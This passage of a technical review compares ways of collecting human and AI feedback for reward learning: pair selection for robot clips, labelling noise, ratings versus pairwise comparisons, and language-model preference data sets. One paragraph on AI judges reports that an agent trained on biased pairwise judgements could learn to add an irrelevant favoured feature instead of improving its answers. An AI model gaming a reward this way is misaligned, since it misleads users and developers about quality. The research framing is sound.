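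| | Clear queries, dial task | Success, dial task | Average success, ε = 0.5 | Average success, ε = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 47% | 14% | 25% | 23% |
| LiRE | not reported | 46% | 37% | 33% |
| *OPRL* | 32% | 57% | 46% | 40% |
| *CLARIFY* | 76% | 78% | 58% | 55% |
| True rewards | n/a | 77% | 87% | 87% |

The first two columns are for ε = 0.5. At that setting, *CLARIFY* had the best average of the six preference-based methods on all nine tasks, including two with walking or running robots. Some of its leads are uncertain, since *OPRL*'s success on the dial task had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. *CLARIFY* also remained far below training on true rewards in the harder tasks. For example, the arm closed a box 29 per cent of the time with *CLARIFY* and 95 per cent of the time with training on true rewards.

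### DAPPER: robots trained from scratch

In the 2017 procedure, one gradually improving policy supplies all the clips. Kadokawa and colleagues argue that each version resembles the one before, so the clips become hard to tell apart. *DAPPER* instead trains a new walking policy from scratch after every ten queries and keeps all the old ones. People or a simulated annotator then compare the newest policy with earlier ones.

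The algorithm also trains a discriminator, a network that predicts from past "can't decide" answers whether a labeller could choose between two trajectories. The new policy earns

$$r = (1-\beta)R^H + \beta R^D$$

where R^H is the reward model fitted to the labellers' choices and R^D is the discriminator's average prediction when it compares the robot's behaviour with that of earlier policies. Kadokawa and colleagues set β to 0.6. The robot therefore earns reward partly for walking as people prefer, and partly for walking in a way that people could easily compare with what they have already seen.

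Kadokawa and colleagues counted how many queries each method needed before a policy came within 0.02 of the target posture, up to a limit of 2,000. *DAPPER* needed the fewest at every margin. When the annotator's margin was 0.4, the methods that drew clips from a single policy never reached the target. *DAPPER* without the discriminator's reward also failed, because it produced too few answerable pairs to learn the posture. They estimate that *DAPPER* needs about a tenth as many queries as earlier approaches, though it still takes hundreds. *DAPPER* also failed when they raised the margin well beyond what they had seen in people, because the annotator then answered almost no queries.

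Each round takes 13 to 14 minutes, nearly all of it spent training the policy from scratch, while a person needs little more than one minute to give ten answers. A run with 300 queries would last almost seven hours, and the labeller would work for 35 minutes of that time. In the simulations, *DAPPER* still finished in about half the time of the fastest single-policy version, which needed many more rounds.

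### Why the clearest pairs are not the best ones

The value of a pair depends on more than whether the teacher can answer it. Mu and colleagues report the share of clear queries for four tasks, and *OPRL*'s policies did better than MR's in all four even though a smaller share of its queries were clear. In the hammering task, only 13 per cent of *OPRL*'s queries were clear, against 50 per cent for MR. If skipped pairs counted towards the limit of 1,000 queries, *OPRL* learned from about 127 labels and MR from about 503. *OPRL* succeeded 15 per cent of the time and MR almost never. The two reward models have the same structure, so the most likely explanation is that *OPRL*'s labels resolved disagreements among its reward models, while many of MR's confirmed what the model could already predict.

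This result probably overstates how well selection by disagreement works. The teacher never errs on the pairs it answers, so an ambiguous pair wastes one of *OPRL*'s queries but never gives it a wrong label. When Mu and colleagues labelled *OPRL*'s pairs themselves, a third of their answers contradicted the true reward.

Asking only about the clearest pairs also does badly. Mu and colleagues replaced rejection sampling with a rule that always chose the map distances with the highest predicted share of clear pairs. Success fell from 78 to 61 per cent on the dial task and from 68 to 49 per cent on a task in which the arm sweeps an object into a target area. They attribute this to a loss of diversity, since pairs chosen by the same criterion tend to be alike. In the worked example, such a rule would select only pairs that are far apart on the map, so the reward model would never be trained to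 distinguish a good clip from a fairly good one.

Kadokawa and colleagues found the same thing with *DAPPER*. They could make the algorithm favour earlier policies that the discriminator predicted would be easy to compare with the newest one. Favouring them strongly raised the share of answerable queries but slowed learning, because the same few policies kept appearing. They chose a setting so weak that, by their formula, the algorithm draws the easiest policy at most 0.1 per cent more often than the hardest. Nearly all of the discriminator's benefit must therefore come from its effect on how new policies walk. Simply rewarding each new policy for being as different as possible from the old ones worked less well, because the robot explored too much and converged more slowly.

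The methods also help when no pair is ambiguous, because varied clips differ more in their features, which makes labels more informative. *S-EPOA* learned faster than its competitors with a teacher that made no errors, and *DAPPER* beat the single-policy method even when the annotator answered every query, so easier labelling cannot explain either result.

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) selects pairs of robotic-arm clips without estimating their quality. It draws random pairs and keeps those in which the arm moves a lot, measured by how thinly its positions are spread through space. From these, it picks pairs in which the arms move in different directions. This would rule out a clip of an arm that barely moves, which reward models can disagree about strongly even though it shows a labeller almost nothing, but it could still select a pair in which the arms miss a door handle by the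 same distance on opposite sides.

Ni and colleagues added *SENIOR* to two existing methods, PEBBLE and MRN, and tested the combinations on six tasks, such as opening a door or a window. Average success after a million steps rose from 53 to 86 per cent with PEBBLE and from 54 to 97 per cent with MRN. Their scripted teacher always chose the clip with the higher reward, so none of this improvement came from avoiding labelling errors. *SENIOR* also gives the robot a bonus for visiting rarely seen states that resemble those in preferred clips, so the results combine the effects of the bonus and the chosen pairs.

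### What skips, ties and mistakes cost

In the *CLARIFY* benchmark, raising ε from 0.5 to 0.7, which widens the range of pairs that the teacher skips, lowered average success on the arm tasks by about 3 to 5 percentage points for each method in the table. The choice between *OPRL* and *CLARIFY* made a larger difference, 12 to 14 points. The benchmark includes no run in which the teacher answers every query, so it does not measure the full effect of skipping. Skipping can do much more damage than these figures show. For three of the seven arm tasks, Mu and colleagues used better stored data than LiRE's designers had, to prevent every method from failing under their skipping teacher.

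LiRE's results also need qualifying because Mu and colleagues discarded close pairs in their experiments, whereas LiRE normally records them as ties. A tie gives two clips the same position in a ranked list, so every comparison with one also provides information about the other. Even without ties, LiRE almost matched *CLARIFY* on a walking task, with an average return of 789 against 796. The benchmark cannot show which method would perform better if LiRE kept its ties.

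Wrong labels can do more harm than missing ones, depending on the gap in return between the clips. Under the Bradley–Terry model, choosing the worse clip when the gap is 0.1 raises the loss for that label from 0.64 to 0.74. At a gap of 5, the same mistake raises it from 0.01 to 5.01, so the reward model has to change much more to fit it. Random choices between equal clips are correct on average, since the model gives each clip a probability of one half. They do harm mainly when there are few labels and a flexible network fits each random choice as if it were a real preference.

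Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, measured the effect of labelling mistakes that can fall on any pair. They reversed 20 per cent of the choices in existing sets of human labels, leaving ties alone, and trained policies on six tasks. With Preference Transformer, a reward model based on Bradley–Terry, the average score fell from about 77 to 67 on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. With DPPO, which trains a policy without a reward model, the score on one hopping task fell from 108 to 29.

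Their own method, SARA, averaged about 78 in both conditions. It puts all the preferred clips in one set and all the rejected clips in another. An encoder learns what distinguishes the sets, and the robot earns reward at each moment according to how closely its behaviour so far resembles the preferred set. A few mislabelled clips barely change what a set has in common. But SARA doesn't keep track of which clip beat which, so it depends even more than *CLARIFY* on preferred clips being better than rejected ones on average.

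Those scores may understate the harm from mistakes. All six tasks come from the D4RL collection, which Mu and colleagues avoided because policies trained on its data can do well even with wrong rewards. On one walking task, Preference Transformer scored 110 with the original labels and 109 with a fifth of them reversed.

Researchers still use *B-Pref*'s teachers to test the effects of noisy feedback. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) simulated users who preferred robots with different speeds, heights or energy use, and trained a separate reward model for each user. With 12 users and a standard training method, adding *B-Pref* noise lowered average satisfaction on two of four tasks and raised it on the other two, though some of that is chance because each setting had only three runs. The paper's new method, which lets one user's policy serve as the starting point for another's,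 improved satisfaction on all four tasks with or without noise. Difficulty in training the policy limited these robots more than label errors did.

### When an AI model does the labelling

A scripted teacher needs a reward function, which preference learning is supposed to replace. Language models and vision-language models can instead label clips from a written description of the goal. They also have difficulty with ambiguous pairs without anyone programming that difficulty in.

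GPT-5 labelled postures more accurately when Kadokawa and colleagues gave it *DAPPER*'s pairs than when both clips came from a single policy, and the robot learned the posture only with *DAPPER*'s pairs. After up to 1,000 queries, the best policies trained with *DAPPER* were on average 0.005 from the target, well within the required 0.02, while those trained with pairs from a single policy were 0.318 away. *DAPPER* therefore worked even with about 15 per cent of its labels wrong, though its varied policies would also have given it an advantage with a perfect labeller.

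The task suited GPT-5 in one respect, because height and tilt are visible in the still frames it was given. A stumble between two frames would not be. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAPL* that single frames contain too little information about movement for a model to judge precisely how well a robot keeps to a commanded speed, so they gave GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, a series of evenly spaced measurements from each trajectory instead.

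*MAPL* addresses pairs that are ambiguous because the criteria conflict. For example, one four-legged robot may keep to the commanded speed but wobble, while another stays level but lags behind. Earlier systems asked a language model for a single verdict, so it had to weigh speed against stability without saying how. In *MAPL*, the model judges speed, stability and smoothness separately, and may declare a tie on any of them. The algorithm asks several times and takes the majority answer, which removes occasional errors but not a bias that affects every answer the same way.

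A reward model with three outputs learns from the three sets of labels. The algorithm adds the outputs with fixed weights to get a score for each state, then rewards the robot for the change in score from one step to the next:

$$r_t = \sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1})$$

Chen and colleagues chose this form to make learning more efficient. It also removes the additive constant that comparisons leave unknown, because a constant added to every score cancels out when the change in score is calculated. The robot therefore has no incentive to prolong an episode just because all its scores are high.

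On flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles, policies trained this way performed as well as or better than policies trained with a reward function written by an expert. Separating the criteria does not resolve every conflict. The smoothness instructions still need a rule that a trajectory without a stumble beats one with a stumble, even if its movements are slightly less smooth. The labels also no longer contain information about how much speed is worth a given loss of stability. Chen and colleagues set the weights by hand, at 1.5 for speed, 1.0 for stability and 0.1 for smoothness, and raised the smoothness weight to 0.25 for stairs and obstacles.

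## Experiments that set ratings against comparisons

The methods in those simulations all use pairwise comparisons and look for better pairs to compare. In the rating-based reinforcement learning of White and colleagues, a person instead watches one clip at a time and puts it in a class, such as "bad" or "good", or one of five classes from "very bad" to "very good". Kaufmann and colleagues call this type of feedback critique and describe it as arguably the most direct. Unlike a comparison, a rating indicates whether a clip is good or bad in itself, but people may rate clips less consistently than they choose between them.

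### From classes to rewards

The reward model adds up its predicted rewards along a clip σ to get the return R̂(σ). It then rescales the returns of all the clips rated so far, a set called X, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$\tilde R(\sigma) = \frac{\hat R(\sigma) - \min_{X}\hat R}{\max_{X}\hat R - \min_{X}\hat R}$$

The n classes divide the line from 0 to 1 into stretches, with boundaries b₀ = 0, b₁ and so on up to bₙ = 1. The predicted probability that the person puts a clip in class i is

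$$Q_i = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R - b_i)(\tilde R - b_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{-k(\tilde R - b_j)(\tilde R - b_{j+1})}}$$

When R̃ lies between the two boundaries of a class, the exponent for that class is positive and the others are negative, so that class gets the highest probability. The designer sets k, which represents how consistent the rater is. With five equal classes and k = 30, a clip in the middle of the scale has a 62 per cent chance of being rated "ok", 19 per cent each for "bad" and "good", and about 0.5 per cent for each extreme. Training adjusts the reward model to make the person's actual ratings more probable.

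With only two classes and a boundary b between them, the formula simplifies to

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\tilde R - b)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the boundary in place of a second clip. If k is 10, the person rates a clip 0.1 above the boundary "good" 73 per cent of the time. In effect, the person compares every clip with an imaginary one that is just good enough. This anchor exists only in the person's mind and may change without anyone noticing.

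The person's ratings also determine where the boundaries lie. The algorithm sorts the rated clips by predicted return and places the boundaries so that each class contains as many clips as the person put in it. If the person called six clips "bad" and four "good", the boundary goes halfway between the sixth and seventh lowest returns. If the six lowest clips are not the six that the person called bad, training pushes the model to reorder them.

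Rescaling removes the zero point of the reward. Adding 100 to every return adds 100 to the minimum and the maximum, so R̃ stays the same. Multiplying every return by ten doesn't change it either. If episodes can end early, an agent trained on these rewards could therefore face the same problem as one trained on comparisons of equal-length clips. The absolute information is in the class labels and the boundaries. A developer can see that a person rated 95 per cent of the latest clips "bad", or check whether a new clip's return is above the boundary for "good". Subtracting the boundary from the returns would give the reward a meaningful zero, but White and colleagues don't describe doing this.

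Critics of pairwise preferences also object that each one provides only one bit of information. A rating with two classes provides no more than that, and usually less early in training. If only 5 per cent of clips are good, a rating provides at most 0.29 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always "bad". A person who rates two falls can report that both are bad but not that one is better, which is the reverse of the critics' complaint about comparisons. White and colleagues acknowledge that very uneven classes can impair learning and that their method does not try to distinguish clips within a class.

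Ratings order many pairs of clips from few answers. If a rater labels six clips "bad" and four "good", those ten answers give 24 pairs in which the good clip should rank above the bad one. Comparing the same ten clips in five separate pairs gives only five orderings, although each is a direct judgement and may be more reliable.

### Ratings and preferences from 20 people

White and colleagues first used scripted teachers, with 1,000 queries for a two-legged walking robot and 2,000 for a four-legged one. For the two-legged robot, ratings in five or six classes led to better walking than comparisons did. For the four-legged robot, ratings in two or three classes worked better than comparisons, but more classes made performance worse, perhaps because the researchers had spaced the boundaries between classes evenly. One of the researchers then rated clips of Cheetah, a simulated running robot,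 using between two and eight classes, with three runs for each number. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight.

The user study nevertheless used two classes. Seven people trained Cheetah to run, seven trained a swimming robot, and six trained a one-legged robot called Hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips of one to two seconds and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order, with a ten-minute break between. Participants first watched sample videos of good and bad behaviour, which gave them a common standard for the ratings.

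White and colleagues report that ratings led to similar or better performance than comparisons. On Cheetah the averages were similar, partly because one participant's ratings produced a robot that ended with a reward below −10, while every other run ended above zero. Ratings did better when the researchers averaged only the three most successful participants. But selecting participants by their results excludes failures like the run that ended below −10, and asking for absolute ratings may cause such failures if a person misunderstands the standard. An author who tested both methods also got better results with ratings, in a single run of each.

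The backflip had no reward function to measure success, so White and colleagues watched videos of the best robots from each method. They thought the robot trained on ratings came closer to the backflip they had in mind. They do not mention hiding which method had produced each video.

In questionnaires, participants found comparisons more demanding and discouraging than ratings, and felt they had done the task more successfully with ratings. But they liked the two methods equally. One participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

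### Answers per minute and clips per minute

On average, participants gave 14.03 ratings or 8.7 preferences a minute. White and colleagues conclude that a preference takes 62 per cent more time than a rating, and that ratings are easier and more efficient. But a preference query shows two clips, so the table also gives the rates per clip.

| | Ratings | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per minute | 14.03 | 8.7 |
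| Seconds per answer | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Clips judged per minute | 14.0 | 17.4 |
| Clips judged in 30 minutes | 421 | 522 |

A preference took 62 per cent longer than a rating on average. That is less than the 100 per cent expected if a second clip simply doubled the work, so the delay is no evidence that comparing is hard. People comparing clips got through 24 per cent more of them in a given time than people rating them. Cheetah was the only task on which a preference took more than twice as long as a rating, and White and colleagues attribute this mainly to pairs of very similar videos.

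They may be right, because Kadokawa and colleagues found that people often could not decide between postures equally far from a target, and Cheetah clips may have differed just as little. But White and colleagues did not vary the similarity of the pairs or report times for close and distant pairs separately. Each task also had different participants, so seven slow or careful people could have produced part of the difference. Cheetah has a known reward function, so an experimenter could test this by plotting the time for each answer against the gap in return between the two clips.

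*To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Girard and colleagues, 2021) asked people to judge how human-like an animated speaker's gestures were. People spent an average of 25 seconds on a page with two videos when they compared them and 31 seconds when they rated each on a five-point scale, so comparing took 19 per cent less time. White and colleagues found the same percentage reduction: their participants needed 6.9 seconds to compare two clips and would have needed 8.6 to rate both. The agreement is partly coincidence, because the gesture interface let people play both videos at once only when they were comparing.

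Ratings therefore save time when a developer needs many answers, but comparisons are faster when the goal is to judge many clips. Neither figure measures how much a reward model learns per minute, which also depends on how often the answers are wrong.

### How reliable the answers are

Suppose one labeller calls a run good if its return is at least 3, and another only if it is at least 6. They will disagree about a run with a return of 5, even though both would prefer it to a run with a return of 4. A comparison removes the effect of such differences in standards. If developers average ratings from several people, the result depends on both the quality of the run and the standards of the people who rated it.

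A single labeller's standard can also change. In the two-class formula with k = 10, a clip at 0.5 has a 73 per cent chance of being rated "good" if the boundary is at 0.4, but only 27 per cent if the boundary moves to 0.6. A labeller who gets used to seeing a robot fall might start rating the better half of the falls "good". The ratings would then also be relative, but to a changing set of remembered clips. White and colleagues list inconsistency from fatigue and lapses of attention as an unsolved problem.

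Such drift is not always large. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two language-model responses were on a five-point scale, and rated some pairs twice with the order reversed. They gave the same overall similarity rating both times in 16 of 24 cases, and the average change was a third of a point. However, the sample is small, and the annotators rated similarity rather than quality.

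*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* reports the broadest test of scores against comparisons, covering seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned 100 workers either to give numbers or to choose the larger of two items. They then converted the numbers into choices to compare error rates, counting a tie as half an error.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
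|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitches of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Numbers of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

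For the taglines and search results, which have no correct answers, the error is the share of answers that disagreed with each other. Comparing had a lower error than rating on every task, by 2 to 29 percentage points. The times are medians for the whole task, so they have the same problem as White and colleagues' rates. If each of the ten piano notes appeared in one pair, the people comparing gave five answers instead of ten, and each answer took about 13 seconds in both formats.

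*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that scores need not contain as much information as comparisons, even though they can be turned into an order, because people may not make the same errors in both formats. For example, somebody who misjudges two distances by hundreds of miles may still know which is longer.

A comparison still conveys less than an accurate number, so the researchers also tested how well five workers' answers could recover the true values. Comparisons gave a better order on all three tasks they analysed. They also gave smaller errors in the values for city distances and piano notes. Scores gave slightly smaller errors for spelling mistakes, but the difference was far smaller than the variation between samples. Before measuring the errors, the researchers rescaled both the estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1, to imitate prior knowledge of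 the range. This favoured comparisons in a way that matters to the critics, because it supplied the zero point and scale that comparisons alone may leave unknown.

The accompanying theory assumes that each format has its own level of random error. In both formats, the squared error of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of answers, so the better choice depends on the noise in each format, not on how many answers are collected. But the upper bound on the error from comparisons is at least 400,000 times the lower bound, so a designer cannot use the theorem to work out at what noise level to switch formats. The practical advice is to measure the noise in each format with a small pilot on items with known answers.

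### Gestures and paintings

Robot clips are more like gestures and paintings than city distances, because they have no true quality that everybody accepts. Wolfert and colleagues analysed answers from 100 people, who each judged videos both by rating them and by comparing them. The average of 12 people's answers had a reliability of 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings, where 1 means that the averages contain no disagreement. For one person chosen at random, reliability was 0.23 for comparisons and 0.14 for ratings, so one person's answer was a poor guide to another's in either format.

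Ratings and comparisons produced similar but not identical rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.44. Both formats showed a larger difference in quality between the models that differed more. Participants had no clear preference between the formats, although 56 per cent chose comparisons, which is not significantly different from half. Wolfert and colleagues warn that a method that wins comparisons by a large margin may still be poor if the other method is very poor. They recommend training raters with examples of poor and excellent videos before they begin.

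Checco and Demartini (2016), in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, asked 600 online workers to judge ten well-known paintings by giving one to five stars, by giving any positive whole number, and by comparing all 45 pairs. Each worker then saw the three resulting rankings, without labels, and chose the one that best matched their taste. Excluding ties, 243 workers chose the ranking from their comparisons, 107 chose the one from stars, and 98 chose the one from free numbers. The format a worker had used last had an advantage, but the ranking from comparisons was chosen most often in all six orders of the three formats.

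The comparisons had a different advantage, because each worker made 45 of them but gave only ten star ratings. Five rating levels also can't fully rank ten paintings. The experiment shows that people recognise their preferences in a ranking built from all the pairs, but not that one comparison is more informative than one rating. Comparing all the pairs also took longer than rating the paintings. Checco and Demartini estimate that choosing pairs adaptively would take about as long as rating.

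*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most closely matched evidence. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, judged 150 Chinese paintings. They rated each painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality, and compared half of all possible pairs on the same qualities, with ties allowed. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparisons produced higher agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, with larger gains on the more subjective qualities.

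Comparisons outnumbered ratings by 45,900 to 3,750, but Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements. Some of the advantage may come from the coarse rating scale. With 50 paintings and five levels, at least ten paintings must share a level, and an expert cannot express any difference among them.

They then combined the formats. Comparisons determine a position q for each painting, and paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on serve as anchors. A final formula turns positions into scores:

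$$\hat s = 1 + \frac{4}{1+e^{-(aq+b)}}$$

The constants a and b, fitted to the anchors, supply the scale and the zero point that comparisons lack. To check the result, the researchers calculated positions by two procedures. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.157 points with anchors and 0.282 without them.

### AI models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and a model may fail in ways that people do not. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour worse responses that contain an irrelevant feature the judge likes. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for absolute scores. An agent trained on such preferences could learn to add the irrelevant feature instead of improving its answers. This is evidence against using comparisons with AI judges, but it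 does not show that people are as easily distracted.

Asking for a comparison can also make a weak preference look strong. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored pairs of responses on a ten-point scale. The average gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36 points, yet the same models picked winners when asked to compare, and often picked a different one when asked again. The Bradley–Terry model predicts such flips for responses of equal quality, so the scores and choices are consistent. Repeating the question can reveal the near-tie, but a developer who asks only once gets the same label as for an obvious win.

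Combining comparisons with scores, which had worked with the experts, also helped an AI judge. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that processes images and text, to score paintings by training it on its own judgements. Before training, the correlation between its ranking and the experts' was 0.504. Training on its raw scores raised this to 0.557. Training on majority votes over pairs raised it to 0.628, but the scores bunched near the top of the scale. Converting the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5 before training raised the correlation to 0.709 and spread the scores out.

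The design of the scale matters too. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares scores from language models with those of 12 graduate students, who rated 150 items on each of three scales. Models and people agreed most on the 0–5 scale, which is consistent with White and colleagues' finding that three to seven classes worked best. So poor results with a two-class or hundred-point scale would not show that all ratings are unreliable.

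### Formats between a rating and a comparison

The simplest alternative to ratings and plain comparisons is to let people skip a pair or call it "about equal". *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) added a "skip" button because people often saw no difference between the two trajectories in the pairs its reward models disagreed on most. It also showed people more pairs chosen at random.

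White and colleagues argue that two ratings of "good" may be more informative than a tie, since they imply both that neither clip is strongly preferred and that both are good. But if the rating classes are broad, a barely acceptable run and a perfect one are both "good", even though a person might prefer the perfect one every time. Two matching ratings are therefore weaker evidence than a tie that the clips are equal, though they are better evidence that both are acceptable.

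An interface can record some absolute information alongside comparisons by splitting the tie option into "both good" and "both bad". People seem able to use more than one kind of tie consistently. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators labelled 100 pairs using two kinds of tie and two labels for which side was better. All three agreed on 70 pairs and chose three different labels on only five.

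White and colleagues imagine a user who thinks A is better than B but both are bad. Splitting the tie does not help this user, but asking for a rating of the preferred clip would. If the user prefers A and rates it bad, B must be bad too, so one extra answer expresses the whole opinion without further viewing. If A is good, B could still be good or bad. Bıyık describes algorithms that learn from both comparisons and ratings of single trajectories. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings to learn the general standard, then using comparisons to refine it.

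Other formats measure how strongly a person prefers one clip. Some commercial language-model data sets have a few grades of preference. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, use a slider that runs from −1, a strong preference for trajectory Q, to 1, a strong preference for P. In their model of a person who makes no errors, the slider position is

$$\psi = \frac{R(P) - R(Q)}{\beta}$$

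as long as the gap is smaller than β. At larger gaps, the person pushes the slider all the way. Suppose β is 8. A gap of 4 then gives a position of 0.5 and a gap of 2 gives 0.25, so the algorithm can infer that the first gap is twice the second. An ordinary choice would give the same label for both. The slider still provides no zero point.

Wilde and colleagues prove that, when people answer without mistakes, the worst-case error after a series of slider answers is never larger than after ordinary choices on the same pairs. A choice shows only which side of a boundary the true weights lie on, while a slider position short of either end gives an equation that the weights satisfy. This advantage is no longer guaranteed when people place the slider imprecisely, but Wilde and colleagues report that sliders still led to better learning than choices in a driving simulation and in two user studies,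 which included a robot that serves drinks.

Sliders share a problem with ratings, which is that people use the scale differently. If the saturation point β is 8 for one person and 4 for another, a reward gap of 4 gives slider positions of 0.5 and 1. Wilde and colleagues' algorithm therefore estimates each user's saturation point along with the reward weights. Sliders also provide little information when two trajectories are nearly identical. If placement errors are the same size everywhere and the slider stays short of its ends, the information about a feature's weight grows with the square of the feature difference. A pair with a difference of 2.4 then provides 576 times as much information as one with a difference of 0.1.

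Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, do not ask labellers for numbers. Their distinguishability query shows two pairs of trajectories. The labeller first says which pair is easier to tell apart and then gives a preference only for that pair, so they never have to choose between the trajectories in the harder pair. If difficulty depends on the gap in return, the first answer also shows which pair has the larger gap.

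Asking labellers which of two pairs is easier to compare can settle choices between gambles and certain outcomes that ordinary rankings leave open. A 50/50 gamble between the best and worst performances has a higher average return than the middle one exactly when the gap between best and middle is larger than the gap between middle and worst. With returns of 1, 2 and 100, the gaps are 1 and 98, so a labeller will find the top pair far easier and a single answer is enough. With returns of -10, 0 and 11, the gaps are 10 and 11, so the labeller faces a near-tie between pairs instead of between clips.

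Feng and colleagues expect the queries to reduce mental effort, and they report faster learning on standard benchmarks, particularly in classical control tasks. But the labeller has to watch four clips, which would take about 14 seconds at the pace of White and colleagues' participants. A pair can also be easy to tell apart because of a conspicuous but irrelevant difference. For example, a bright robot is easy to distinguish from a dark one even if they walk equally well, so the instructions have to make clear that "easier" means easier to tell apart in quality.

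*Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes an interactive display that lets people judge larger groups of behaviours at once. Simulated skeletons trained this way performed up to 60 per cent better than those trained with side-by-side comparisons, for the same amount of labelling time. The study had few participants. They could also choose what to compare, so the gain may come partly from better selection of examples.

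## Language-model preference data and what training on it does

Developers of language models have collected far more pairwise labels than robotics researchers, and some of their records show how often the critics' two complaints apply. For *Llama 2* (2023), an openly released family of models, Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons. An annotator wrote a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model and had to choose one. The annotator also gave the choice one of four grades: significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure.

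Meta trained one reward model on helpfulness and another on safety, then tested each on held-out comparisons of its own kind.

| Annotator's grade | Helpfulness model agrees | Safety model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

On the closest pairs, both reward models did little better than chance. Annotators may have been guessing, or they may have noticed small differences that the reward models did not detect. Meta also found that annotators agreed with each other less on similar pairs, which suggests that guessing explains at least part of the decline. The overall figures are not unusual for the period. The reward model in *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), for another family of language models, matched human judgements about 65 per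 cent of the time.

Meta put the grades to use by adding a margin m to the reward model's loss:

$$-\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function and r is the reward model's score. If the chosen response scores 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training with the margin pushes the scores further apart. Meta gave clearly different pairs a large margin and similar pairs a small one. This improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially on the clearly different pairs. The grades therefore contained information about strength of preference that a choice alone doesn't, although Meta had to decide how many points each grade was worth.

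### How often annotators agree

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) measures agreement in two later data sets using weighted kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, with larger penalties for larger disagreements. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where three to five people judged each of 12,000 pairs. HelpSteer2's annotators scored the responses, and the researchers took the difference between two scores as the preference. Agreement can therefore also be low when people don't compare responses directly.

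As with the robot clips, labelers can disagree without anyone making a mistake. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that traces disagreement to ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and differences in values.

People are also inconsistent when they give absolute scores. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person. The median annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these pairs in the PRISM data set and on roughly a third in PluriHarms. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since the prompts in a pair are not identical, but a developer who replaced comparisons with scores would still have noisy labels.

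### How often both answers are bad

Meta's annotators also recorded whether each response in the safety data was safe. Both responses were safe in 47 per cent of the pairs, and only the preferred one was safe in 18 per cent. Both were unsafe in the other 35 per cent, so the preferred response in those pairs was bad in the sense that White and colleagues had in mind. That share would probably be lower for ordinary conversations, because Meta had told these annotators to write adversarial prompts.

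On Chatbot Arena, ordinary users can vote for either of two answers, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.8 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Users chose "both are bad" 17.0 per cent of the time and a tie 18.7 per cent of the time. At *RSI Arena* (2026), which ran for four days at a conference and online, 129 of 1,291 valid votes (10 per cent) were for "both are bad". The two arenas had different voters, models and checks on votes, so the lower figure is not evidence that users have become easier to satisfy.

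White and colleagues imagine a user who prefers A but thinks both answers are bad. That user can cast only one vote, so neither site can measure how often the winning answer was bad. On Chatbot Arena, some of the 64 per cent of votes that picked a winner may have gone to bad answers, and some of the "both are bad" votes may have come from users who clearly preferred one answer.

Chen and colleagues also used these votes to test whether people's standards change. They selected 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed, such as dated versions that a company promises not to update. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The rise persisted when they compared each voter only with themselves, and when they controlled for the kind of prompt. In 2024, when users cast 92 per cent of these votes, the stronger model's share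 of the decisive votes did not change, so people had become harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better.

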